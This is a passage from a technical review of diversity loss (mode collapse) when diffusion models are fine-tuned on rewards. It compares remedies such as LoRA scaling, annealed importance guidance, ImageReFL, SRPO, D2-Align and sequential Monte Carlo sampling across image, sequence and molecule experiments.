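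Chance may also contribute. Even if two types have the same average reward, a small batch will usually favour one of them, and a type that drops out of the samples no longer provides any signal to bring it back. This would fit the results in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), which introduces LOOP. LOOP generates several images per prompt and compares each image's reward with the average reward of the others, which makes the gradient less noisy. On Stable Diffusion 2, LOOP with four images per prompt reached an aesthetic score of 7.71, compared with 6.68 for DDPO, and its images were more varied on all four animal prompts tested, as measured by CLIP feature distance. LOOP used four times as many images per prompt, so the comparison isn't at equal computation.

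### Should training leave the early steps alone?

Several remedies focus on the early steps, which fix an image's layout. In the DiverseGRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues varied how many denoising steps images shared and found that the first third of the chain accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weak in these early steps because it divides by the noise variance, which is largest at the start. DiverseGRPO drops that division and penalises changes only during the first few steps.

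Barceló and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), adds noise to a finished image and trains only on the steps that denoise it again, so the image's broad structure is already in place. With fixed starting points, HRF kept the Vendi Score at 9.9 but raised the aesthetic score by only 0.07. A version that selected its starting points during training achieved 68% of DDPO's reward gain with 13% of DDPO's loss of diversity.

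Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach in *iADD*. Their method starts by updating 5 of 20 steps, chosen to favour early ones, and gradually adds the rest. During sampling, it also drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIP similarity as the reward, iADD scored 0.383 and DanceGRPO 0.389 on prompts about animals. Inception Score, which is higher when images are both recognisable and varied, was 1.304 for iADD and 1.275 for DanceGRPO. The average LPIPS distance between images from the same prompt was 0.769 for iADD and 0.762 for DanceGRPO, so iADD's advantage in variety is small.

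Their theory gives stronger support for updating few steps than for updating early ones. They prove that updates spread across the chain move the finished image further than late updates do, but a larger movement could just as easily bring images closer together. Their second result is about how much the sampler compresses volume. With the same amount of computation, updating few steps preserved 1,605 more units of log-volume than updating all of them. Averaged over the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion's latent image, that is about 10% more width per dimension.

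The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The same network runs at every step, so training on late steps also changes the early ones, as the DRaFT and ReFL experiments showed. HRF also limits which images training can reach, while iADD's comparison only changes which steps receive an update.

### Rewarding images for being unusual

A different remedy is to make an image's reward depend on the rest of its group. DiverseGRPO clusters the images for a prompt by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus proportional to 1/√w, where w is its cluster's share of the group. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its final DreamSim diversity was 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, at nearly the same PickScore.

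In the competition model, this bonus stops a type from dying out, because a type's bonus grows as its share shrinks. With rewards of 1 and 1.5 and the paper's bonus weight of 0.7, the two types settle at 28% and 72%. Those shares don't depend on how common each type was in the base model, so the bonus preserves variety but doesn't produce the target distribution.

GARDO multiplies an above-average image's advantage by its distance from the nearest other image in the group. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose training reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also periodically replaces the penalty's reference model with the current model. On GenEval, GARDO matched the unpenalised run's score of 0.95 and had a diversity of 24.95, above the base model's 21.8. Without the distance weighting, diversity was 19.98.

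If training with an ordinary KL penalty reached its optimum before each replacement of the reference model, n rounds would lead to p_base(x) exp(n r(x)/λ), which is the target distribution at temperature λ/n. Repeated replacement therefore lowers the effective temperature without limit, so something else has to preserve the variety of samples.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu et al.) proposes DRIFT, which makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the group that lie closest together, adds noise to the prompt's representation, and rewards increases in diversity along the chain. In tests with models including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, DRIFT produced 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at matched reward.

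The diversity reward proposed by Liu and colleagues can change which policy is optimal, although they say it does not. When they add up the increases in diversity along the chain, the sum reduces to a bonus for the diversity of the finished image. If this bonus left the optimum of reward-only training unchanged, collapse would still be optimal.

### Matching a group of images to their rewards

TMPO, by Li and colleagues, tries to give every image in a group a probability that suits its reward. One training round works as follows:

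1. Start from one prompt and one draw of noise, and branch three ways at three points in the chain to make 27 images.
2. Turn the rewards into weights, q_i = exp(βR_i)/Σ_j exp(βR_j), where β is an inverse temperature.
3. Calculate the probability density P_i of the noisy steps that led to each image, and divide by the group's total to get p_i.
4. Run a clipped policy-gradient update with A_i = log q_i − log p_i as the advantage.

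An image gets a positive advantage when its path has too little probability for its reward. The weights don't include p_base, so even perfect matching would not give the target distribution.

In the PickScore experiment on FLUX.1-dev, TMPO scored 24.28, slightly above Flow-GRPO, with a feature diversity of 0.252. In compressed form, its images were typically about 30% farther apart than the base model's. This added variety isn't evidence that TMPO stayed faithful to the base model's distribution.

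*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor method, Uni-TMPO, which standardises the rewards within each group and directly minimises KL(q ‖ p), whose gradient is Σ(p_i − q_i)∇_θ log P_i. On the same PickScore task, it reached 24.30 with a diversity of 0.258. In a simulated robot task with a short and a slightly longer route to the same goal, reward maximisation took the short route in 95% of successful runs and Uni-TMPO in 55%. When the researchers blocked the short route, only the Uni-TMPO policy reached the goal.

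### Testing TMPO's proof

Li and colleagues argue that reward maximisation is inherently mode-seeking. They define q(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z over sampling paths τ, and derive

E_π[R] = −KL(π ‖ q) − H(π) + log Z

where π is the model's distribution of paths and H is entropy. This identity is correct. Maximising reward is therefore the same as minimising KL(π ‖ q) + H(π). They then ignore H(π) and conclude that reward maximisation amounts to minimising a reverse KL divergence.

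They ignore H(π), the term that causes the collapse. KL(π ‖ q) alone is lowest when π = q, which keeps every type. Adding H(π) penalises spread and moves the optimum to the highest-reward type alone. Their conclusion about reward maximisation is right, but they wrongly attribute it to reverse KL. Reverse KL also penalises dropping a type, contrary to what they suggest, because the other terms grow even though the dropped type's own term is zero.

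The proof also doesn't cover KL-penalised training, because it starts from expected reward alone. A KL penalty changes the optimum to the target distribution, which keeps every type, although Li and colleagues claim that the penalty doesn't alter the reward-maximisation objective. Collapse with a penalty would therefore require a very low temperature, a model too limited to represent the target, or training that gets stuck. A low temperature is plausible for Li and colleagues' baselines, which use a KL weight of 0.03 and divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. If two images' rewards differ by one standard deviation, the target odds between them are then e^(1/0.03), or about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

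TMPO's own guarantee has a gap too. The sampler's steps are Gaussian with fixed variance, so for freshly sampled paths

log P_i = −½ Σ |ε_i|² + constant

The constant is the same for the whole group, so p_i depends only on how large the random noise draws were, not on whether the finished images resemble each other. In the first update on a new batch, the log p_i term averages to zero, leaving ordinary reward maximisation with an unusual baseline. Later updates on the same batch resist moving away from the model that generated it, which slows training but doesn't change where it ends.

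The same calculation applies to Uni-TMPO if it uses the same kind of steps. For large groups and a fixed reward scale, its average update increases log E[exp(βR)], which is also highest when every image has the maximum reward. In addition, Uni-TMPO skips any group whose rewards are all equal, so it can't restore a rare type that is exactly as good as a common one.

The gap comes from a shortcut in TMPO's derivation. The GFlowNet condition it builds on multiplies the reward by P_B, the probability of the noising path back from the finished image. Li and colleagues set P_B to 1 because each node in their sampling tree has one parent. But many paths can lead to nearly the same image, and P_B accounts for them.

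The experiments still found more variety. In one small test, Uni-TMPO kept all five peaks of a reward, while reward maximisation kept one. Some other part of the methods probably helps. When Li and colleagues fixed TMPO's branching points instead of moving them during training, diversity, measured by log-distance, fell from 0.204 to 0.121. Much longer runs would show whether the types settle at stable shares or keep disappearing slowly.

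### What reward gradients change

With the same noisy sampler and a smooth reward, policy gradients and full-chain backpropagation follow the same gradient on average. For a single Gaussian step, integration by parts gives

E[r(μ + σε) ε/σ] = E[∇r(μ + σε)]

The left side uses only reward values, and the right side uses the reward's gradient. In the one-dimensional worked example, policy-gradient training would therefore follow the same average path as direct backpropagation. Both eventually collapse because they share the same objective.

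The exact gradient adds speed because it is much less noisy than a policy-gradient estimate. If the reward is linear in d dimensions, backpropagation gives the exact gradient from one sample. The policy-gradient estimate from one sample has an average squared error of d + 1 times the true gradient's squared length. At d = 16,384, it takes about 16,000 images to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. Real rewards aren't linear and network weights are shared, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes DRaFT's 200-fold advantage over DDPO unsurprising.

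It is still unclear whether policy gradients and direct backpropagation lose the same diversity at equal reward. Practical versions of direct backpropagation often truncate the chain or use a deterministic sampler, so the equality above no longer holds. Small batches can also make the two methods differ. A policy gradient can compare samples on two separate reward peaks, but in direct backpropagation the information about which peak is higher comes only from rare samples in the valley between them, which a small batch will usually miss.

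Direct backpropagation might therefore lose variety mainly within each type of image, while policy gradients eliminate whole types. An average distance between images could hide this difference. None of these policy-gradient experiments includes a direct-backpropagation run with the same base model and reward. A fair test would also match the sampler and trainable weights, then compare the number of types and the spread within each at several reward levels.

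## Attempts to hold the collapse back, and what human raters saw

Many developers keep the reward-maximising objective and try to limit its side effects. Their remedies address three suspected causes: the distance that training moves the model, changes to the early sampling steps that determine composition, and biases in the reward model. LoRA scaling, early stopping, diversity bonuses, mixed sampling and corrected rewards have no known link to the target distribution, so the evidence for them consists of measured trade-offs and human votes. Sequential Monte Carlo sampling has such a link and does not change the base model's weights.

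### Moving the model less far

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a fine-tuned model closer to the base model. They trained with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and scored the images on PickScore. This tested how much of the gain carried over to another reward, but it did not measure diversity. For early stopping, they took checkpoints from before the end of the run. For LoRA scaling, they finished the run and then multiplied the LoRA weights by a factor below 1, which gives a model between the base and fine-tuned ones. For the KL penalty, they trained a separate model at each penalty weight. LoRA scaling worked best, and they applied it to their multi-reward model with a factor of 0.75.

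Jena and colleagues interpret LoRA scaling as a penalty on the weights. Near its minimum θ*, a training loss looks like (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Adding the penalty α(θ − θ_base)ᵀH(θ − θ_base) moves the minimum to

θ = θ_base + (θ* − θ_base)/(1 + α)

This is the fine-tuned model with its LoRA weights multiplied by 1/(1 + α), so a factor of 0.75 corresponds to α = 1/3. The result requires the same H in the loss and the penalty. An ordinary squared distance between weights would shrink some directions more than others. The argument also assumes that the quadratic approximation holds all the way back to the base model, and it concerns weights rather than the distribution of images.

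The worked Gaussian example suggests why scaling might beat early stopping. In one dimension, the two methods give the same models. They differ once we add the more sharply curved second coordinate y. Stopping at the best time for x leaves a standard deviation of only 0.004 in y, against a target of 0.30. Scaling the finished sampler back to the same point in x leaves 0.58 in y, because scaling restores every direction by the same proportion. With the best setting for each method, the KL divergence from the target is 0.36 for scaling and 0.63 for early stopping. A real network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so this is only a possible reason for Clark's result.

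### Dropout and diversity bonuses

Clark and colleagues also tried changing the reward. Reward dropout did not stop the collapse. A bonus for dissimilar images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and neither Euclidean distance nor LPIPS was a satisfactory measure of dissimilarity.

Part of the problem may be which images the bonus compared. To save computation, Clark and colleagues paired each image with one other image instead of comparing every pair. Their small runs used 45 animal prompts and four images per batch. If they drew the prompts independently, only about one pair in 45 shared a prompt, so the bonus mostly rewarded differences between animals and gave the model little reason to vary its images of the same animal. The bonuses in policy-gradient methods such as DiverseGRPO avoid this by comparing images for the same prompt.

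A bonus for distance between samples also doesn't depend on the base model. In the one-dimensional example, adding c times the average distance between two samples to the expected reward gives an optimum at μ = 2 and σ = 2c/√π. Setting c to about 0.63 restores the target's standard deviation of 0.71, but no value of c moves the mean from 2 to the target's mean of 1. Squared distance works even less well, because the samples collapse completely if c is below 1/4 and spread out without limit if c is above 1/4.

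### KL weights in practice

Jena and colleagues tested how much the KL weight matters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, backpropagating through only the last step, with eight weights from 0.1 to 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best images at 0.1 and broke down at larger weights. SDXL gave good images at 10, and small weights did not visibly improve them. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so the sweep used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

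The breakdown at large weights points to a problem with the optimisation, because the base model has a penalty of zero and a larger weight should bring the best model closer to it. Jena and colleagues used the same learning rate in every run, and a rate that suits a weak penalty can be too high for a strong one.

There is a more basic reason not to treat these experiments as tests of the KL penalty in the standard objective. Both teams penalised the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks' noise predictions. Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step, while Jena and colleagues summed it over the chain but let gradients reach only the last step. Neither penalty could directly constrain the early steps, which determine the image's composition. With a deterministic sampler, a squared penalty also has no entropy term to keep samples apart. The poor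 results are therefore weak evidence of how a correct penalty on finished samples would perform.

### Annealed importance guidance

LoRA scaling weakens the effect of fine-tuning equally at every sampling step. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps need more protection, because they determine which mode a sample ends up in, while later steps add detail. In their example, a one-dimensional mixture with peaks at −1 and 1, the sampler reached both peaks when it started from a very noisy state but only refined its position within one peak when it started from a nearly clean state. They also argue that pulling the late steps towards the base model suppresses the change of style that the reward was meant to produce.

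Their remedy, annealed importance guidance (AIG), needs no further training. At each time it combines the noisy distributions of the base model and the fine-tuned model:

p_AIG(x, t) ∝ p_base(x, t)^γ(t) × p_θ(x, t)^(1 − γ(t))

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a weighted average of the two scores, which the sampler uses in place of either one:

s_AIG = γ(t) s_base + (1 − γ(t)) s_θ

The schedule sets the base model's weight to γ(t) = 1 − t^p, where t runs from 0 at noise to 1 at the image. The base model therefore has all the weight at the start and none at the end. Halfway through, its weight is 50% for p = 1, 75% for p = 2 and 97% for p = 5. A user can change p without retraining, but the sampler has to run both networks.

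AIG doesn't sample from the target distribution. If the sampler fully equilibrated at every noise level, the finished images would follow the collapsed distribution p_θ, because γ ends at zero. AIG preserves variety only because late steps usually refine a partly formed image without replacing it. That depends on what the fine-tuned network has learned, since a network with the point-mass velocity field (c − x)/(1 − t) would still pull nearly every sample to c in the last few steps.

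Jena and colleagues note another limit of AIG, which is that it assumes every mode of the base model has a high-reward region nearby. This is usually true when the reward mainly changes style, but may fail when the reward concerns the number or positions of objects. AIG improved image quality much more than agreement with the prompt.

### Measuring spread separately from style

FID can favour a collapsed model over a varied one. In one dimension, it equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the base model's features follow N(0, 1). A nearly collapsed model with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has an FID of 0.81, while a model with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of 1.

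To avoid this, Jena and colleagues introduce the spectral covariance distance. They compute the covariance matrix of each model's image features, list its eigenvalues in order, and add up the squared differences:

SCD = Σ (λ_i^base − λ_i^tuned)²

Here each λ_i is an eigenvalue, not a temperature, and measures the spread of the features along one principal direction. Shifting or rotating all the features together therefore does not change the score. The collapsed model above scores 0.98 and the shifted one scores 0. A logarithmic version compares ratios of eigenvalues instead.

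The measure would give a perfect score of zero to a model that produced entirely the wrong images, as long as they were as varied as the base model's. A perfect sampler of the target would not score zero, because the target is usually narrower than the base distribution. The logarithmic version also needs careful handling, because Jena and colleagues generated only 2,000 images, 50 for each of 40 prompts. In a 2,048-dimensional feature space, the covariance of 2,000 images has at least 49 eigenvalues equal to zero, whose logarithms are undefined.

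They used these distances, FID and recall to draw reward–diversity curves for each remedy. Recall is roughly the share of the base model's range that the fine-tuned model still covers. AIG had the best trade-off for both models trained on PickScore, and a smaller lead for those trained on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty with PickScore, but seemed worse with HPSv2. LoRA scaling also looked competitive on FID but did worse on recall and spectral distance, especially for SDXL. Clark's ranking of LoRA scaling and the KL penalty therefore doesn't hold for every reward and measure.

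In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each screen showed nine images from AIG and nine from the unregularised DRaFT model, made for the same prompt from the same starting noise. Voters preferred AIG for both diversity and quality, and rated it no worse on agreement with the prompt. Giving every voter equal weight barely changed the result. AIG generally had the lower reward, so the preference for its quality is also evidence that DRaFT had over-optimised. The study did not compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether people would notice AIG's advantage over remedies that need less compute.

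### ImageReFL and the switch between models

Sorokin and colleagues' combined generation uses the base model for the early steps and then switches to the fine-tuned model, instead of changing gradually as AIG does. An ordinary ReFL model still had to be used for most of the sampling steps to improve the images much, so they also changed the training.

ImageReFL starts from a real photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate level, lets the model denoise it, and backpropagates the reward through a single step, as in ReFL. The model learns to improve images whose composition comes from the photograph. This alone led to severe overfitting, so ImageReFL also uses the pretraining loss and makes every fourth update a standard ReFL update. The pretraining loss pushes the model somewhat towards covering the whole range of photographs, but the optimum of the combined objective is not the target distribution.

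The models trained on HPSv2.1 compare as follows. Diversity is the average cosine distance between DINO image features for the same prompt, and FID measures the distance from real photographs:

| Base model | Method | HPSv2.1 × 100 (trained) | ImageReward (not trained) | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.16 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 1.02 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
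| | ReFL, last 30 of 40 steps | 36.83 | 1.07 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| | ImageReFL, last 10 steps | 37.00 | 1.18 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.48 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 1.30 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| | ReFL, last 20 of 40 steps | 37.02 | 1.45 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| | ImageReFL, last 5 steps | 37.00 | 1.52 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Most of ImageReFL's gain in diversity comes from leaving the early steps to the base model. When ordinary ReFL also left those steps to the base model, it matched ImageReFL's diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and exceeded it on SDXL. ImageReFL's new training mainly improved quality as measured by rewards not used in training. On SDXL, AIG had a higher HPSv2.1 score and more diversity, while ImageReFL had better ImageReward and FID.

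Sorokin and colleagues then asked 20 people to compare rows of images from ReFL and ImageReFL, collecting 4,800 votes. ImageReFL's win rates were:

| Question | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2.1 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse | 74.0% | 74.1% | 68.5% | 77.3% |
| Closer to the prompt | 51.8% | 56.5% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| More attractive | 45.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 68.8% |

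These votes confirm that people can see the difference in diversity that feature distances measure. They also show that preserving diversity need not make images less attractive, except for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1. The vote did not include the base model, so it does not show how much diversity ImageReFL itself loses.

### SRPO and relative rewards

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, put more of the blame on the reward. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), scores the same image against two versions of the prompt, one with a desired word such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted word. The reward is the difference:

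r(x) = f(x)ᵀ(C_1 − C_2)

Here f(x) is the vector of image features, and C_1 and C_2 are the features of the two texts. A bias toward red that raises both scores equally cancels out when they are subtracted. But the difference is still a reward function, so the point-mass lemma applies to it, and enough training could make the images alike.

SRPO also uses a technique called Direct-Align to train the early steps. It adds a known noise ε to a clean image, lets the network remove a small part of that noise, and subtracts the rest exactly:

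x̂ = [x_t − Δβ ε_θ(x_t, t) − (β_t − Δβ) ε]/α_t

The recovered image stays sharp even when x_t is mostly noise, so the reward model gets a realistic input at every step.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev and had trained annotators rate images for 500 prompts, with five people rating each prompt. The percentages are the share of images that received the top grade, "excellent":

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU-hours |
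|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV raised the training reward without producing more excellent images. Chance could explain the difference between DRaFT-LV's overall result and the base model's, but ReFL's drop is larger. The reward gains were small compared with other runs, so people rated ReFL's images worse when its HPSv2.1 score was still far from extreme.

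SRPO's advantage must come mainly from its reward, because Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did no better than the base model. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because Shen and colleagues steered SRPO towards realism and fine texture and the annotators rated realism and detail, while the other methods were trained to maximise a general preference score. A ReFL model trained with the same relative reward would be a fairer baseline.

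Another of their experiments seems to contradict the advice to fine-tune only the late steps. They used Direct-Align and PickScore to train one model on the noisiest quarter of the chain, one on the whole chain and one on the cleanest quarter. Annotators compared the three models' images for 200 prompts and marked the worst of the three as hacked if it was too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. They marked the model trained on the cleanest quarter much more often than the other two.

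The two findings concern different failures, lost diversity and artefacts. Using the base model for the early steps protects diversity because those steps determine composition. Many of the reward model's biases involve texture and colour, which the late steps determine, so training only those steps encourages artefacts. A method that leaves the early steps unchanged may therefore still need a better reward for the late ones.

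### D2-Align and preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, also trace the loss of diversity to biases in the reward model. They call it preference mode collapse, and they noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the HPSv2.1 score of glossy images. Instead of choosing such words by hand, their method, D2-Align, learns a correction vector b for the text features e:

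ẽ = e_− + ω(e_+ − e_−), with e_± = normalise(e ± b)

The corrected reward is the similarity between the image features and ẽ. The method sets ω = 1.5, so ẽ is roughly e + 2b when b is small. It first freezes the generator and trains b for 3,000 steps to maximise the corrected reward on the generator's images. It then freezes b and trains the generator for only 20 steps by backpropagating the corrected reward.

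The loss for b trains it to give high scores to the base model's images, without reference to human judgement or a known bias. So b probably points towards features those images share. If so, D2-Align works partly by rewarding images for looking like the base model's, much as a penalty for departing from the base model would.

To measure the collapse, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and tones. They trained models on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward:

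| Model | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with learned b | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
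| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Only the layout score compares images for the same prompt. The other scores mainly test whether the model still responds to differences between prompts, which it could do while drawing the same image every time for each prompt. The layout score is also flawed, because it counts an image with the wrong number of objects as different from the others.

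The DanceGRPO rows are the cleanest test because only the reward changes between them. The correction restored variety, but it also removed 82% of the gain in HPSv2.1, and the scores for aesthetics and prompt following returned most of the way to the base model's values. We would expect these results if b mainly kept the model close to its starting point. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because D2-Align kept 65% of DanceGRPO's reward gain while scoring above the base model on all four measures of variety. That comparison is still hard to interpret, since D2-Align used 20 generator updates and the policy-gradient methods used 300.

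Chen and colleagues ran two studies with 20 raters each. In one, raters compared five models on 100 prompts and chose D2-Align as the best overall 48.2% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. It won 61.7% of votes on detail but only 29.0% on colour. In the other, raters picked the model that best showed the requested diversity, using 80 sets of images. For style, D2-Align received 37.3% of votes, the base model 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. For tone, the shares were 33.7%, 26.7% and 7.7%. Raters could therefore see the policy-gradient models' loss of diversity, but neither study included a ReFL or DRaFT model.

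### Sampling towards the target without fine-tuning

Sequential Monte Carlo methods avoid reward maximisation by keeping the base model fixed and changing only how they sample from it. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines its goal as a target distribution with a temperature. A basic sampler of this kind works as follows:

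1. Start a population of samples, called particles, from fresh noise.
2. Move every particle one step with the noisy base sampler.
3. Estimate exp(−V) for each particle, which is high if it is likely to lead to a high reward, and weight the particle by how much this estimate has risen.
4. Draw a new population in proportion to the weights, so that promising particles multiply and others disappear, then return to step 2.

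*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the classical method samples exactly from the target distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles and exact value estimates. LoRA scaling, AIG and corrected rewards have no such guarantee. In practice, samplers use finitely many particles, and their value estimates are inexact because the final reward is often hard to predict from a partly denoised image.

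A small population can also lose variety. If one of 16 particles has a log weight 10 above the rest, its copies fill more than 99.9% of the places on average after resampling. If this happens late in the chain, the copies can differ only in detail. Keeping one image from each population avoids near-copies in the final set, but takes 16 times as many network calls per image.

Changing the sampler doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation. Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL) adjusts the starting noise by gradient ascent on the reward, so it still optimises for the highest score. It is also slow; Jena and colleagues estimate that it would take around 775 GPU-hours to generate images for a standard set of about 1,600 prompts, compared with less than half an hour for AIG.

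*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) introduces DAV, which searches for varied, high-reward samples during generation and then trains the model on them, so later users don't have to run the search. Because DAV needs only reward values, it is also suitable for discrete data, which has no pixel gradient.

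## Evidence from molecules, sequences, video and small models

Nearly every result so far comes from text-to-image models trained on learned preference scores. The point-mass lemma doesn't depend on the type of data or on the reward being learned, so the collapse should also appear with other data and with rewards that involve no neural network. Experiments in other settings mostly agree, but few measure diversity, and fewer still compare it at equal reward.

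### DNA and protein sequences

Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT, their method with a KL penalty and learned starting noise, on two sequence tasks. In TFBind, each sample is an eight-letter DNA sequence, and the reward is how strongly it binds to a human transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes. Only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences exist, and the dataset covers essentially all of them, so the true reward of any sample is known. They trained a reward network on half the data and fine-tuned the diffusion model against it. The diffusion model represents each sequence as an 8 × 4 grid of numbers, which lets gradients pass through it.

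| Method (λ = 0.01 where there is a KL penalty) | Learned reward | Genuine reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct backpropagation, full chain | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Direct backpropagation, random truncation | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Direct backpropagation, last 20% of the chain | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

ELEGANT also backpropagates the reward through the chain, so it differs from the first row only in its KL penalty and learned start. Without the penalty and learned start, the model produced the same sequence every time, while two samples from the base model differ by 5.3 single-letter edits on average. Truncating the gradient barely improved the genuine reward.

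The collapse also makes the reward network's errors more harmful. A collapsed model produces only one sequence, favored in training for its high learned score, so if the network overestimates that score, every sample is affected. When the samples are varied, their errors differ, and a single overestimate affects fewer of them.

ELEGANT still lost a lot of diversity. In a run at λ = 0.005, samples differed by 2.5 edits, less than half the base model's figure. The low temperature explains some of this, but the run had probably not reached its target either. If the base model generates all 65,536 sequences about equally often, a model that generates only the best one has a KL divergence of log 65,536, or about 11. At this temperature, the KL penalty for that model is only 0.055. The learned reward can't exceed 1, so if the best sequence scores close to 1, any model with a much larger divergence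 has a lower objective. ELEGANT's reported divergence was 82, or 41 if the printed definition leaves out the usual factor of one half.

The second task, GFP, uses variants of a fluorescent protein with 237 amino acids. ELEGANT raised the learned reward from 0.90 to 0.98, while diversity fell from 2.4 edits to 2.2. The policy gradient with a KL penalty reached a reward of 0.96 and a diversity of 2.0. The published comparison doesn't include direct backpropagation on GFP, so the clearest biological evidence of collapse comes from eight-letter sequences.

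Uehara and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its LAION Aesthetic score. Direct backpropagation reached 8.80, with a KL divergence of 6.03 from the base model. ELEGANT, which adds a penalty, reached 8.62 with a divergence of 0.34. They saw severe collapse without the penalty by the tenth epoch, when the score was only about 7, although they did not measure image diversity.

### Recent work on molecules and proteins

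Recent biomolecular papers often use reinforcement learning or distillation instead of reward gradients. *ProteinZero* (2025) reports that protein generators trained with online reinforcement learning converged on a narrow set of high-reward solutions. Adding diversity to the reward often made training unstable, so *ProteinZero* uses a separate loss that spreads out the proteins' internal representations.

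*Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) attributes collapse partly to the reverse KL divergence in the usual training objective. As with image models, this explanation holds only if the model cannot represent its target or training fails to reach the optimum.

Diversity is also hard to measure. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises many earlier methods for rewarding proxies such as novelty or entropy instead of the diversity of the current set of samples. Novelty usually means the share of generated molecules that are absent from the training data. *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation* (2025) notes that QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules, already lists nearly every stable molecule within its constraints.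 A moderate fall in novelty on QM9 could therefore mean that the model generates fewer implausible molecules, so it isn't good evidence of collapse.

These papers support the view that maximising reward reduces the diversity of samples from molecular generators too. They provide little evidence on whether using reward gradients makes this worse. Testing that would require comparing methods with and without reward gradients on the same generator and reward.

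### Exact rewards on small image models

*Implicit Diffusion* (Marion, Korba and colleagues, 2024) used simple formulas as rewards. For MNIST digits, the reward was the average pixel brightness. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was the brightness of the red channel minus the average of the other two. Neither formula is subject to the scoring errors of a learned preference model.

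Their algorithm samples and trains in a single loop. It keeps a queue of batches at different stages of generation. Each iteration advances every batch by one step, then uses the batch that has just finished to compute a reward gradient and update the weights. This avoids running the whole sampler before each update, but the finished samples come from a mix of older and newer weights.

Marion and colleagues noticed "some mode collapse" on MNIST and a milder form on CIFAR-10. This suggests that samples can lose variety even without a faulty reward model, as the lemma predicts. But the evidence is weak, because they showed selected images from their most extreme settings and did not measure diversity.

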